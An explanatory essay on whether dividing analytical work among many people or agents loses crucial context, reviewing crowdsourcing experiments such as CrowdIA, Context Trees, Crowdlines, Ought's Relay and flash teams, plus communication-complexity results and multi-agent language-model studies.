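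The run with one item per slice lost its only report about the stock exchange because of insufficient context, and good work afterwards could not make up for that. So it doesn't follow that context was a fifth of the problem.

Mistakes also changed as they moved along the pipeline. Some were inherited, as when a missing report led to a missing profile. Others compounded, as when a worker joined a wrong fact to a right one because both had dates in April. Li and colleagues also describe accidental cures, in which workers dropped an irrelevant fact because they couldn't connect it with anything they knew about the attack. These cures mainly removed material that should never have got through. Later workers can't restore a fact that never reached them, so in a pipeline like this it is usually safer to keep too much than too little.

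Most workers accepted what they received as correct, even though they knew from the instructions that it came from other workers. Li and colleagues call this "teammate inaccuracy blindness" and contrast it with expert analysts, who usually go back to the raw material before they rely on a colleague's conclusion.

Workers in the last three steps, however, had little to check their input against, because they received facts or profiles in place of the reports behind them. Some recognised poor input and explained what was missing, but they had no way to send the work back. Li and colleagues suggest adding one, which would restore some of the movement back to earlier steps that Pirolli and Card saw in the work of real analysts.

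### How far to trust the comparison

Li and colleagues tested one mystery with one pipeline and, apart from a few repeated steps, ran each condition once, so a difference of two reports could easily be luck. They also set a low bar for recruitment, accepting anyone from any country with an approval rate above 90%, because they wanted to study the mistakes of a broad range of workers.

The number of workers may be a bigger problem. The run with one item per slice used 137 people, the run with three used 49, and the run with everything used 13, not counting repeats of step 5. Two careless people can decide everything when three workers vote on the entire collection, but they can spoil at most one decision when 45 workers vote on separate reports. Because the number of workers changed along with the slice size, we can't tell how much of the difference between the runs is due to the slices.

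Software made the slices of three by grouping reports that mentioned the same people or places, and it put each report in only one slice. With five slices, only 15 of the 105 possible pairs of reports appeared together, so a worker could have three reports and still lack the one that explained them.

An earlier test on the same mystery suggests that it matters which reports workers see together. When Li and colleagues tested CrowdIA in 2018, the software kept seven of 13 reports because they mentioned a known name or other key element. Workers rated the other six, which were grouped in slices with reports about the same people or places. They kept all three that were indirectly relevant, and one that was not. Workers in a preliminary study without such slices had missed the indirectly relevant reports. The slices in the 2018 test had at most 600 words each, about half the length of three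 typical reports in the later experiment.

That crowd came much closer to the answer. The stock exchange reached the final round and lost by one vote to North Bergen, New Jersey, where the terrorists kept the bomb in a carpet shop. One worker who voted for North Bergen pointed out that the explosives had been found there. Workers might have voted differently if they had known that one of the terrorists worked at the stock exchange, but that fact was lost in step 2, as it was in 2019. The 2018 workers were all in the United States, so better recruitment may explain part of their success, but it didn't prevent this omission.

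This problem did not arise when CrowdIA was used on two easier mysteries. In a murder case based on the board game Clue, 76 workers went through nine documents and correctly accused Miss Scarlett. Nearly all the important facts named the suspect they were about: Miss Scarlett visited the victim that night, she would inherit his estate, and her trainer had seen a knife in her bag. Software can connect such facts by matching the name, but if a suspect has two names, somebody has to know that both belong to the same person.

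### Summaries instead of bigger slices

In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) gave workers small slices of the material and a summary of everything else. They also paid some workers to take in all of the material, so their experiment helps show what a summary loses.

One of their texts was *Hard Feelings*, a 4,193-word story by Barbara D'Amato. Two police officers find a man on the floor of a burning flat. One says he was cold and dead, while the other remembers him as warm, so their superiors suspect them of leaving him to die. The second officer had just been packing snow onto another man's burns, so the body felt warm to his cold hands, while the first had been touching a hot wall. The snow seems like a minor detail until the end of the story.

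The researchers cut the story into 29 passages and asked the crowd to rate the importance of each. First, workers summarised groups of four passages. Other workers chose the best summaries and combined them three at a time, and so on until one summary covered the whole story. The crowd then worked back down this tree of summaries. Each worker read the summaries leading from the top to one branch, and rated the most important event in each part of that branch from 1 to 7.

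People tend to overrate whatever they have just spent time on, so software adjusts the ratings:

adjusted rating = (worker's rating ÷ that worker's highest rating) × μ

Here μ is the average adjusted rating of the whole branch. If μ is 0.5 and a worker rates three parts of the branch 3, 3 and 6, the parts' adjusted ratings are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. So an exciting scene can't outrank the subplot it belongs to.

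Verroios and Bernstein compared this method with a local condition, in which workers saw only the four consecutive passages they rated, and a global condition, in which they read the whole story. They repeated the comparison with *The Master Plan*, a 104-minute film divided into 30 scenes. Four experienced freelancers who had read or watched everything supplied the standard. The measure was precision at k, the share of a method's top k scenes that were also in the freelancers' top k.

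On the film, workers using the tree were three to four times as precise as the local workers for lists of up to eight scenes, and one and a half to two times as precise for longer lists. On the story, they were about one and a half times as precise on average for lists of up to 11 passages. They also came close to workers who had seen everything. With lists of six, they did significantly worse than those workers on the story, but not significantly differently on the film.

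These effects are large, but the significance tests make them look more certain than they are. Each test used 210 combinations of the same ten ratings per item, and all the ratings for a text depended on one set of summaries. The gap could be quite different with another story or another set of summaries.

In an intermediate condition, workers rated four passages after reading only the top summary. This worked nearly as well as the full tree for the story. For the film, the results fell between those of the tree and the local condition, apparently because the summary left out too much of the plot. So a paragraph can supply most of the missing context if the important events fit into it.

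The tree was expensive. Rating the film cost $210 with the tree, $60 with local slices and $80 with people who watched it all, so at this length it would have been better to pay for the viewing. The method makes more sense for material that nobody has time to get through. Suppose there are n passages that take T minutes each, r workers do every task, and each summary combines b items. Verroios and Bernstein estimate the total work as

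T × r × [2n + 3(n − 1)/(b − 1)]

compared with T × r × n for the local method. When b is 4, the tree takes about three times as much work, and this ratio barely changes as the material gets longer. No single worker has to read more than a few passages or summaries at a time.

A context tree might not have solved the terrorist plot. Verroios and Bernstein required workers to use a standard name for each main character, which the requester supplied. In the plot, anyone who could supply standard names would already have worked out the aliases. The end of *Hard Feelings* explains why the snow matters, so a good summary can carry that explanation back to the earlier passage, but none of the 15 reports explains the plot. A worker summarising the report on Devon Citopper might reasonably leave out his job, and the summary at the top would then not mention the stock exchange.

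The same researchers showed that the downward pass can still repair some mistakes, using a puzzle of 462,400 words in a grid. Workers tick words that form a sequence, such as horse, dog, cat and giraffe, and the ticked squares draw a number or letter. Those numbers and letters form sequences of their own, which make a picture of a tennis player. On the upward pass, workers missed so many sequences that much of the player's racket and torso disappeared. Other workers then looked at the rough picture and rated how important the squares below were to it, and the racket and torso became much clearer. The missing pieces were still in the grid, and workers could use the rough picture to decide where to look.

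### Context in sorting and merging

Seeing more also helped crowds with simpler work. In Crowd Synthesis, which André, Kittur and Dow presented in 2014, some workers classified one item at a time and others did so with ten items for context. According to Wang's seminar summary of the study, *Crowd synthesis*, the ten-item version produced the most accurate categories, at the most useful level of abstraction. Workers who used the raw text did almost as well except on abstraction. This fits the example of the tomato sorters, who understood their passages well enough but had trouble judging how broad a category should be. Workers in Crowd Synthesis also got context from the categories made so far, but Chang and colleagues pointed out that this passed on early mistakes.

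Luther and colleagues tested the amount of context more directly in Crowdlines. They asked 153 workers to match up the topics in two introductory psychology syllabuses, each with 25 classes. Some saw both lists in full and could work in any order. At the other extreme, workers saw one pair of topics at a time and had to get through all 625 pairs. Two psychologists did the same task to provide a standard, and the researchers scored agreement with each of them by the F-score:

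F = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of a worker's matches that the expert also made, and R is the share of the expert's matches that the worker found.

| Context | Structure | F, expert 1 | F, expert 2 | Average minutes | Workers who finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.46 | 0.48 | 19.8 | 63.4% |
| High | Medium | 0.41 | 0.44 | 21.6 | 50.0% |
| Medium | Medium | 0.38 | 0.39 | 21.8 | 25.7% |
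| Low | High | 0.39 | 0.39 | 26.6 | 16.3% |

In the top and bottom rows, workers who saw more also had more freedom. The two middle rows are a better test of context because they have the same amount of structure. Compared with workers who saw one list in full and the other a topic at a time, workers who saw all of both lists scored 0.03 higher against one expert and 0.05 higher against the other. Only the second difference was statistically significant. Loosening the structure while keeping the context high added 0.05 and 0.04, respectively. So more context seems to have helped, but it accounts for only part of the best interface's advantage.

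The comparison may understate the benefit because five out of six people gave up on the pairs. Those who finished were presumably unusually patient, yet they did no better than anyone else. On the other hand, the significance tests treated 3,825 topic groups as independent when only 153 people made them.

A second experiment compared giving people raw material with giving them a digest of it. Luther and colleagues gave 115 people 20 minutes to plan a short psychology course. People who could search the web scored an average F of 0.32 against a list of standard topics. People who also had all eight syllabuses in full scored 0.35, which wasn't a significant improvement. People given an outline scored 0.41. Other workers had made the outline by merging the syllabuses in pairs, then merging the results until one outline remained.

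This gives some support to the idea that summaries can stand in for a view of the whole, but the test favored the outlines. The standard was the topics that appeared in the most syllabuses, and the outline listed topics in roughly that order. A digest could also be useless. When workers added one syllabus at a time to a growing list, people using the result scored only 0.28. That version lost an average of 45% of topics in each of seven rounds, while the tournament lost an average of 30% in each of three.

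### Which errors went away and which appeared

More context removed errors that came from missing information. Workers could see why a report about an alias mattered when they read it beside other reports, why the snow mattered when they had a summary of the story, and how broad to make a category when they saw ten items together. These improvements didn't require better workers, which is the strongest evidence in these experiments that some crowd failures come from dividing the material.

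More context led workers to make false connections, like the one with the Dutch passports, and to skip things or do them carelessly because there was too much to read. Workers misread material and neglected the instructions at every slice size. Li and colleagues therefore recommend small slices for extracting facts from long reports and bigger ones for comparing candidates. That may well be good advice for a paid crowd, but a fact about Devon Citopper's job is also most likely to look unimportant when the slices in step 2 are small.

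The workers' carelessness, at least, may have more to do with who they were and what they earned than with how much a person can take in. Verroios and Bernstein's whole-story readers coped well with a text not much shorter than the 15 reports. Those readers had to have an approval rating of at least 97% and earned about $10 each. The comparison is loose, because rating scenes is easier than uncovering a plot. Still, two bored workers and 30 bad explanations are too little evidence to conclude that 15 reports are too much for one person.

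## Do skilled and willing people still fail when each sees only a part?

If the crowd missed the stock exchange because its members had little skill or motivation, skilled, willing volunteers should do much better when work is divided among them. Ought tested this with programmers. Since the 1980s, psychologists have also studied groups whose members each know something different, and Stanford researchers have hired professional designers and developers who didn't know each other to work together.

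### Ten minutes at a time

From September to November 2018, Ought ran an experiment called Relay. The players were 103 volunteer programmers, including people from OpenAI and Ought. They worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that take some insight and a working program to solve. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The website checks answers automatically, so nobody had to judge whether a solution was right.

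The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. Ten minutes later, a second player who hadn't seen the earlier work took over the notes and code, and then a third did the same. A chain of players succeeded if any of them computed the correct answer.

Players started 40 problems, and 25 of these had chains of more than five people. They put in 48 hours of work altogether and solved four problems.

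That compares badly with Ought's estimate that one of these players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem alone. Even at 90 minutes each, a solo player would solve 32 problems in 48 hours. But Ought didn't run a controlled comparison with solo players, and people who work alone get stuck too. Most chains were also fairly short. Forty-eight hours is 288 turns of ten minutes, and one chain used 41 of them, so the other 39 problems got about six turns each. Some chains may have stopped where a solo programmer would have carried on.

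### The bug that 41 players left in place

The longest chain worked on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. A pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9, and the players' program tracked the digits with a row of true-or-false switches. One line wrongly set the switch for a number's first digit to false. The error remained at the end of the chain, after nearly seven hours of combined work, and it probably contributed to the failure.

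Unlike a crowd worker who had only the report about Devon Citopper's job and couldn't have known who he was, every Relay player could open the whole program. But the players didn't have time to take it in. To see that the line was wrong, a player had to understand both the problem and how the program was meant to solve it. For factored cognition, too little time may have much the same effect as missing information, because a worker with 15 minutes can't use material that takes an hour to understand.

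A self-contained task might have exposed the bug. Somebody could have written a slow, simple program, without reading the existing code, that counted the shortest of these numbers one by one, and compared its total with the main program's. But somebody first had to suspect the code enough to ask for the check, much as the librarian had to suspect that the money came with conditions.

One player later described opening ten pages of notes that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the notes took the full ten minutes, leaving no time even to rewrite them for the next person. This player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. The player added that people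 couldn't always find such a step, such as when debugging.

Players also invented rules for their notes. They put labels in square brackets and struck out text so that later players would know what to skip. On one problem, players spent several turns tidying the document and writing down next steps. Nobody measured whether any of this helped.

Relay had some successes. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and got the answer. Another chain missed the correct answer by about 0.00000001 after 13 attempts, which counts as a failure but hardly shows that the players failed to cooperate.

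The organisers drew no firm conclusion. The players were new to this way of working and might have become better at dividing problems with practice. Most worked on only a few problems, and those who worked on more took few turns on each. One organiser said afterwards that it was unclear whether to blame the choice of problems, the teams or the software. Relay also passed work along a chain, whereas factored cognition usually involves a tree, and the organisers accepted that Relay would be less relevant if the tree turned out to be important. In 2019 Ought moved on to Mosaic, software in which each person sees only one node of a tree.

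The researcher John Wentworth has nevertheless used Relay as evidence against factored cognition. Relay is evidence that bad workers alone don't explain crowd failures, but it is much weaker evidence about what practised people could do.

### Facts that only one person knows

Relay players had a common record. In a hidden-profile experiment, people start with different information and have to talk to each other to combine it. (Researchers have since tried such experiments on groups of language models.)

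Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates, Ann and Bob. All three know the same three strengths of Bob. Ann has six strengths, but each person knows only two of them, with no overlap. Everyone starts out preferring Bob by three strengths to two, although Ann has more strengths overall, six to three. They would vote unanimously for Bob, and adding more voters with the same information wouldn't change that. The group can choose correctly only if its members tell each other what they know.

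This is easier than the terrorist plot in one respect, because each fact about Ann makes sense by itself. Nobody has to work out an alias before realising that a fact matters.

Groups still do badly when each member sees only a part. Stasser and Titus argued in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985) that members often fail to pool what they know because facts they already share dominate the discussion. Tausczik and Boons report in *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds* (2018) that more than 144 papers have tested the finding and that a meta-analysis confirmed the effect is large.

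Part of the explanation is simple probability. If n people know a fact, and each independently has a chance p of mentioning it, the chance that it comes up at all is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a 30% chance of bringing up a fact they know, a fact that all three people know comes up 66% of the time, and a fact that only one person knows comes up 30% of the time. Other causes make this worse. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list two from earlier research: there may be more facts than people can remember, and people recall facts that favour the candidate they already prefer. Tausczik and Boons add that people become more confident in a fact when they hear others repeat it.

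Tausczik and Boons tested whether online crowds have the same problem. They set up crowds of 30 on Mechanical Turk and asked each crowd to choose the best of four job candidates, using scores on 18 skill tests. Each person saw the scores from nine tests. Twelve tests were common, meaning 20 people saw each one. Ten people saw each of another three, and only one person saw each of the last three. Participants could come and go, and they discussed the choice on a forum that kept every message. Thirteen crowds were active enough to be included.

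On average, a crowd mentioned only 19% of the facts. It mentioned 21% of the common ones, 26% of those that ten people knew, and 5% of those that one person knew, or about two of 39 across all the crowds. These numbers don't suggest that people held back rare facts in particular. If people spoke up independently, the formula implies that somebody with a common fact had roughly a 1% chance of mentioning it, and somebody with a unique fact a 5% chance. Unique facts stayed hidden because only one person could bring them up.

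Most people who discussed the evidence gave totals, as in "I only see 3 pluses for A I see 5 for C". This saves time but leaves out which strengths each person saw, and the group needs to know that. If two people in the earlier example each report two strengths for Ann, a listener can't tell whether she has two strengths or four.

Still, in ten of the 13 crowds, the answer that most members reported was correct, even though only a third of the members had started with information that favoured the right candidate. The totals presumably carried enough information to help. The task was also easier than the example of Ann and Bob, because the other members were split between two wrong candidates rather than united behind one. If we instead take the forum statement with the most votes as each crowd's answer, only six crowds named the right candidate.

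Five crowds changed their answer as people came and went, and four of those went from right to wrong, even though latecomers could read the whole discussion. As in Relay, a complete record did not guarantee that the next person would use it well.

These were paid crowd workers, so low effort may explain much of the silence. Tausczik and Boons cite a 1996 experiment in which small groups that met face to face mentioned 67% of the facts that only one member knew. That is far more than 5%, but it still leaves out a third. Training doesn't seem to reliably prevent the problem either. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a popular summary, describes the same failure among trained decision-makers.

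Knowing one's colleagues may help more. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups the evidence in a criminal case. When everybody had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect. When each member had some clues that nobody else had, groups that included people who knew each other did best. The strangers tended to add up their opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information. Salehi, McCabe and colleagues considered familiarity a basic condition for effective teams, so in *Huddler* (2016) they built a system that reunites crowd workers with people they have worked with before. A person consulting copies of themselves, as in Ought's thought experiment, would presumably have this advantage in full.

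### Professionals with a plan

Hired experts have done better than the Relay players or the crowds, at least when the work followed a known pattern. For *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues recruited 22 freelance designers, user researchers and web developers with high ratings from earlier clients. The freelancers worked in six teams, each of which had to turn a sketch into a working web app for planning a party.

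Three of the teams received a workflow. A designer drew a rough version of the app, a researcher listed its problems, and the designer revised it. A developer then built the software, a researcher tested it with users, and the developer fixed the problems found in testing. Each block of work had a description, a time limit, a specified input and output, and one person responsible. The other three teams had the same software and brief but had to make their own plan.

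All six teams produced an acceptable app. The teams with a workflow averaged 13 hours of work, while the self-managed teams averaged almost 24. People in the self-managed teams often made up work while they waited for a colleague. They also did tasks in an unhelpful order, for example running the final user test on the rough drawings and never testing the software.

With three teams on each side, the reported significance level of 0.05 is the lowest the test could give. The slowest team with a workflow beat the fastest team without one by only 17 minutes. But the average gap is large and has a believable explanation.

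So dividing the work in advance can help skilled people. But these experts could see more than their own part. They all had the whole project's timeline, a group chat and a shared folder, and a block lasted hours. The order of the steps came from an established method for designing software, which had been refined on many earlier projects by people who worked on them from start to finish. Flash teams resemble Cascade in this respect, because its designers also did much of the thinking beforehand. Retelny and colleagues didn't compare experts with amateurs, so their experiment can't show how much of the success was due to skill.

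They also ran a team that made a short animated film, and had one person, the director, take part in the whole process. The director and the illustrator fell out over the artistic direction, and the director replaced the illustrator.

### Changing the plan halfway

The Stanford researchers next tried flash teams on projects where nobody knew all the steps at the start. *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) reports that the pilot teams "kept failing" because nobody could divide such projects completely in advance. The paper gives no figures for these pilots, but the failures led the researchers to abandon the fixed workflow.

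In the new system, anyone could propose a change to the plan, and the person one level up decided whether to accept it. Three leaders from outside the research team each had six weeks to finish a project. A medical student wanted an app that let ambulance crews report injuries to the hospital before arriving. A group of game makers wanted a storytelling card game, and an employee of the consulting firm Accenture wanted a website for planning workshops with clients.

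The three projects employed 93 freelancers for 3,261 hours. All three leaders got what they wanted, and outside experts judged the products to be at least average for their kind. The organisations made 566 changes to their plans. In the ambulance project, developers noticed that their parts of the app couldn't work without a server, so the student hired three people to build one. Later, feedback from users showed that the design didn't suit the most serious injuries, and the team leads added 15 tasks to redo it.

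Skilled contributors working separately also had trouble making a consistent whole. The game makers hired 12 poets to write short verses for the cards. The verses arrived quickly and were varied, but the leaders wanted a common tone, so they hired another poet as an integrator to go through them all and turn them into a set. Better poets would still have needed an integrator, because a poet who can't see the other verses can't match their tone. A style guide might have helped, but somebody would have had to choose the style before seeing any verses.

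Most changes came from people with some view of the whole. Team leads made 68% of them, project leaders 22% and ordinary members 9%. (The paper's text swaps the last two figures, but its breakdown by project supports this order.) Authority explains part of this pattern, since team leads and project leaders were also the ones who could approve changes. Valentine and colleagues had no comparison group either, so we don't know how the same freelancers would have done with fewer changes. Some freelancers wished the leaders had planned more carefully and changed less.

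*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) examined how fixed workflows affect complex work. According to a reader's notes on the study, 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), workers sometimes saw a better way to do the job, but the workflow prevented them from switching to it. Because each step was designed for one person to complete alone, workers also tended to focus on their own step and lose sight of the product. Teams organised by role could talk and change course together.

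Bernstein concluded from this line of work that the most important goals "cannot be broken down into thousands of independent parts", as he told Stanford News. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that people often can't divide such goals before the work begins. Ought's design doesn't require them to, because a person can read the answer to one sub-question before deciding what to ask next, and can drop a line of questions that isn't working. It is harder to make sure someone notices when the plan has to change. In the ambulance project, developers knew what the app was for and could tell that something was missing. But a worker who gets only a self-contained sub-task may answer it correctly without realising that it no longer matters.

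### What better conditions have fixed

The best evidence is for a good workflow, which nearly halved the hours that professionals spent on a familiar kind of project. Retelny and colleagues compared it only with self-managed teams, though, and they say the next comparison should be with teams led by a project manager. If a manager did as well without the workflow, the workflow's main benefit might be that somebody had thought about the project as a whole.

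There is much less evidence that better notes would help. Relay players found clear next steps useful, and people who discussed the experiment afterwards suggested that one player in every few should only organise the document. Players in at least one chain had already come up with a similar idea. It would be easy to test, but it might just replace ten pages of confusing notes with one page that leaves out the faulty line of code.

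Some evidence suggests that more knowledgeable workers plan better. 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows* reports that Turkomatic's planning succeeded on an interesting range of tasks when the researchers recruited such workers, though requesters could also step in. Testing the Relay organisers' main excuse would require training people for weeks in dividing problems and then measuring whether they improved, which nobody seems to have done.

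Other remedies exist mainly as proposals. 1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021), another set of reader's notes, records suggestions that came from the study of fixed workflows. Workers could press a panic button when a task's design seemed wrong, or send work back to an earlier step. Li and colleagues wanted something similar after the terrorist plot. The suggestions also include hiring project managers to watch the workflow and respond to the alarms. A panic button lets a worker with a small slice report that something is wrong, but somebody still has to know enough about the project to decide what to do.

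## When can short messages replace a view of the whole?

Better workers would have avoided some of the crowds' failures, but not all. No worker who sees only the report on Devon Citopper's job can tell that he is a terrorist unless somebody passes that fact on. Computer scientists have proved how much information workers must exchange in situations like this, and these limits apply to workers of any ability.

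### Counting bits

In *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing*, Yao (1979) imagined two people who each know a whole number that the other doesn't. They take turns sending bits (each a 0 or 1) to work out something that depends on both numbers. Yao asked how few bits would always be enough, and this question grew into the field of communication complexity. The two people can think for as long as they like and agree on the best possible method beforehand, so if they need many bits, laziness or poor training can't be the reason.

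Sometimes one bit is enough. If the two people want to know whether the sum of their numbers is odd, one only has to tell the other whether their own number is odd, even if both numbers have a million digits.

Counting takes nearly as little communication. Suppose ten clerks have 100 invoices each, and a manager wants to know how many of the 1,000 are unpaid. Each clerk sends a number from 0 to 100, which takes seven bits, and the manager adds them up. The manager gets an exact answer from 70 bits without looking at an invoice, and no clerk needs to know anything about the other piles.

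Cascade benefited from this, because its overlap rule replaces the comparison of two whole categories with a few counts.

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for teams of language models, using an idealised version of the networks behind them. The example is state tracking, such as working out whether a light is on after a long series of button presses. Each agent takes one stretch of the series and reports its net effect, and other agents combine the reports. The amount of communication grows with the number of agents but not with the length of the series.

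Counting distinct items is harder. If one reader finds 40 different names in half of an archive and another finds 35 in the other half, the archive could contain anywhere from 40 to 75, depending on the overlap. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015) shows that an exact count can require notes that grow in proportion to the material, while an estimate that is probably within a few per cent needs far shorter notes. The result concerns a reader who goes through everything once with limited memory. It also applies to hand-offs, because one worker would have to pass to the next whatever that reader remembers halfway through.

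### When the sender doesn't know the question

Suppose Alice has a list of n yes-or-no facts and Bob needs to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. This is the INDEX problem. If Alice has to send a single message without hearing from Bob first, she needs about n bits, so she may as well send the whole list.

With 20 facts, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible lists. If Alice sends only 19 bits, she has 524,288 possible messages, so at least two lists must produce the same message. Those two lists disagree about at least one fact. If Bob needs that fact, he will get it wrong for one of the lists, whatever method he uses.

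Allowing Bob some mistakes doesn't let Alice send a much shorter message. Roughgarden presents a proof for random lists and random questions. It implies that if Alice has at least 300 facts and sends one bit for every ten facts, Bob will be wrong at least an eighth of the time.

But if Bob can speak first, he needs only about log₂ n bits to say which fact he wants, and Alice needs one bit to answer. With a million facts, that makes 21 bits instead of a million.

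A bottom-up pipeline puts its workers in Alice's position. The worker taking notes on the report about Citopper's job must decide what to write before anyone has asked about Citopper. The only safe choice is to pass on everything, which defeats the purpose of taking notes. But if someone higher up asks where Citopper works, the same worker can answer in a few words.

The limit assumes that Bob might need any of the facts, but people who write summaries can often guess what their readers will want. The summaries of *Hard Feelings* helped the crowd rate passages because people who summarise a story know that the plot matters. It would be much harder to guess that a vending machine company matters.

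*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) found the same difficulty in language models. One agent had a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and another had an error code that identified the entry they needed. Each recipient could get at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the agent with the code asked first, the team got all 100 cases right. When the agent with the manual had to send entries before anyone knew the code, the team got 74 right. If both agents knew the code from the start, asking made no difference.

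This gap was partly due to a wasteful format that gave every entry its own label. When Chu and Shen packed the manual into a compact code, all 64 entries fitted into the message and the team got every case right without asking. So a team doesn't need to ask first if the whole list is short enough to send.

Sending everything also leaves more work for the person or model that has to read it. With 1,024 entries, the compact version fitted into 256 tokens, but the model that read it got only 22 of 25 cases right. It got all 25 right when Chu and Shen allowed it eight times as much reasoning. Players in Relay had a similar problem with their ten pages of notes.

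The chance to ask questions first doesn't help if the worker doesn't ask them. Gemma, a model from a different family, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges. Its team got 35 cases right with a chance to ask and 37 without.

### When nobody knows what to ask

Suppose Alice and Bob are now investigators who each have a list of phone numbers, and they want to know whether any number is on both lists. Bob doesn't know which of his numbers matters, so he can't just name one for Alice to check. This is called the set disjointness problem. If there are n possible phone numbers, they may have to exchange about n bits, no matter how many times they go back and forth, and even if they accept a modest chance of error.

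The proof is short if Alice and Bob can't make any errors. Suppose Bob's list contains exactly the numbers missing from Alice's. There are 2ⁿ ways to divide the numbers like this, and the right answer is always that the lists don't overlap. If Alice and Bob exchange fewer than n bits, two of these divisions must lead to the same conversation. If Alice then gets her list from one of those two divisions and Bob gets his from the other, they both hear the same messages as before and again conclude that there is no overlap. But in at least one of the two ways to mix the divisions, some number is on both lists, so their answer is wrong.

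Short lists take less communication to compare. According to *The non-adaptive query complexity of testing k-parities* (2012), two people with k items each need about k bits to compare them if both can send messages, and about k log k if only one can. So two investigators with 20 phone numbers each can compare them easily, however many phone numbers exist.

Here are the costs in the worst case, ignoring constant factors:

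| What Alice and Bob want to know | Messages in one direction | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the sum of their numbers is odd | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| How many of n items have some property | log n | log n |
| One entry in a list of n (INDEX) | n | log n |
| Whether two lists overlap, with n possible items (disjointness) | n | n |
| Whether two short lists of k items overlap | k log k | k |

Still, no one has to see both lists in full. Alice and Bob could hire 100 helpers and send each one the phone numbers with a particular pair of final digits. Each helper would compare about a hundredth of the numbers, and together they would find any match. This is good news for factored cognition, because the theorem rules out short messages but not small tasks. The total communication is still large, but each worker handles only a small part of it.

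However, this trick relies on knowing in advance what a match looks like. Two copies of a phone number have the same last digits, so they go to the same helper. No such rule would send Joed Shearper and Devon Citopper to the same helper unless somebody already knew they were the same man.

### Fifteen reports, three at a time

The terrorist plot gives some idea of how many slices it takes to bring together every pair of reports in a small pile. The experiment used five slices of three reports each, and the other figures here are a separate calculation. Those five slices brought together only 15 of the 105 possible pairs. Each slice contains three pairs, so covering every pair takes at least 105 / 3 = 35 slices. This minimum is achievable, with each report in seven slices and each pair together exactly once.

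Li and colleagues point out that if workers have to see three particular reports together, those three could be any of 455 possible trios. They chose slices that didn't overlap because they wanted workers to analyse every report equally often. The arrangement with 35 slices would also have achieved that, but it would have taken seven times the work.

Asking about names is another option. Every worker knew that Joed Shearper was one of the terrorists. Someone could have asked whether each of the 15 reports gave another name for him, which would have turned up Devon Citopper. Asking what each report contained about Citopper would then have turned up more information, including his vendor's ID for the stock exchange. The two questions would have taken 30 readings of one report each, compared with 105 for the 35 slices.

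The difference grows with the number of reports. With 150 reports, each would have to share a slice with the 149 others, two at a time, and so appear in at least 75 slices. That comes to at least 11,250 readings, compared with 300 for the two questions about names.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call this sort of problem k-hop reasoning, where k is the number of links to follow. In their example, different agents know different facts about who is whose boss or friend, and the team has to name the friend of somebody's boss. One agent asks all the others who the boss is and, once it has the answer, asks who that person's friend is. The amount of communication grows in proportion to k and doesn't depend on the amount of text. More agents can handle more text, but they don't reduce the number of rounds of questions, because nobody can ask about the boss's friend before knowing who the boss is.

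These figures somewhat understate the lookups needed for the questions about names. I counted only the two questions that lead to the stock exchange, and a real investigator would also follow some false leads, at 15 lookups each. The anonymous phone calls would take more lookups, since any of the numbers might matter. Workers could also overlook the right answer, though that can happen just as easily when two reports are in the same slice.

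Li and colleagues concluded that the best way to improve the choice of target would be a top-down path, in which workers go back for missing information after receiving feedback based on a broader understanding of the case. This may not need an integrator, since the person asking about Shearper needs only his name and the purpose of the investigation. Good questions could replace an overview when a connection starts from something everyone knows. An overview is more useful when nobody has a starting point, or when there are too many starting points to try.

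### Sending a verdict instead of the facts

A message can be long enough and still leave out what matters. Chu and Shen give the example of a customer who orders one of two types of connector. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent can only report a 50% chance that the order is correct, and combining the two reports still gives 50%. If each agent had instead sent the connector type it knew, which takes one bit, the two messages together would have shown whether the order was correct.

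Verdicts work well when each worker has independent evidence about the same question. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be broken or fine, and three sensors are each right 70% of the time. Each reading multiplies the odds that the machine is broken by 7/3 or 3/7. If two sensors indicate a fault and one doesn't, the odds are

7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3

or 70%. Anyone who receives the three separate probabilities can do this calculation without seeing the readings.

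Chu and Shen measure what verdicts lose by comparing the uncertainty that remains in each case. Leaving aside information that everybody shares, the loss is

H(Y | verdicts) − H(Y | all the evidence)

where Y is the right answer and H is the uncertainty about it. For the connectors, this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the largest possible loss for a yes-or-no question. For the sensors it is zero.

In a test with orders that also specified capacity and temperature, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. The two main models had calculated their own probabilities perfectly, so better workers would not have helped. Tausczik and Boons's crowds had a milder version of this problem when people reported how many strengths a candidate had without naming them.

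### Noise and missing information

Even when workers have everything they need, they sometimes make mistakes, and small error rates add up. The correct report on the terrorist plot contained six key facts. Suppose each fact has to survive three steps, and has a 90% chance of surviving each one. If the losses are independent, the chance that all six get through is

0.9^(6 × 3) = 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15

So a pipeline of fairly good workers would deliver all six facts only 15% of the time. This assumes that each fact is kept or lost independently. If each step either kept all six facts or lost all six, the chance would be 0.9³, or 73%.

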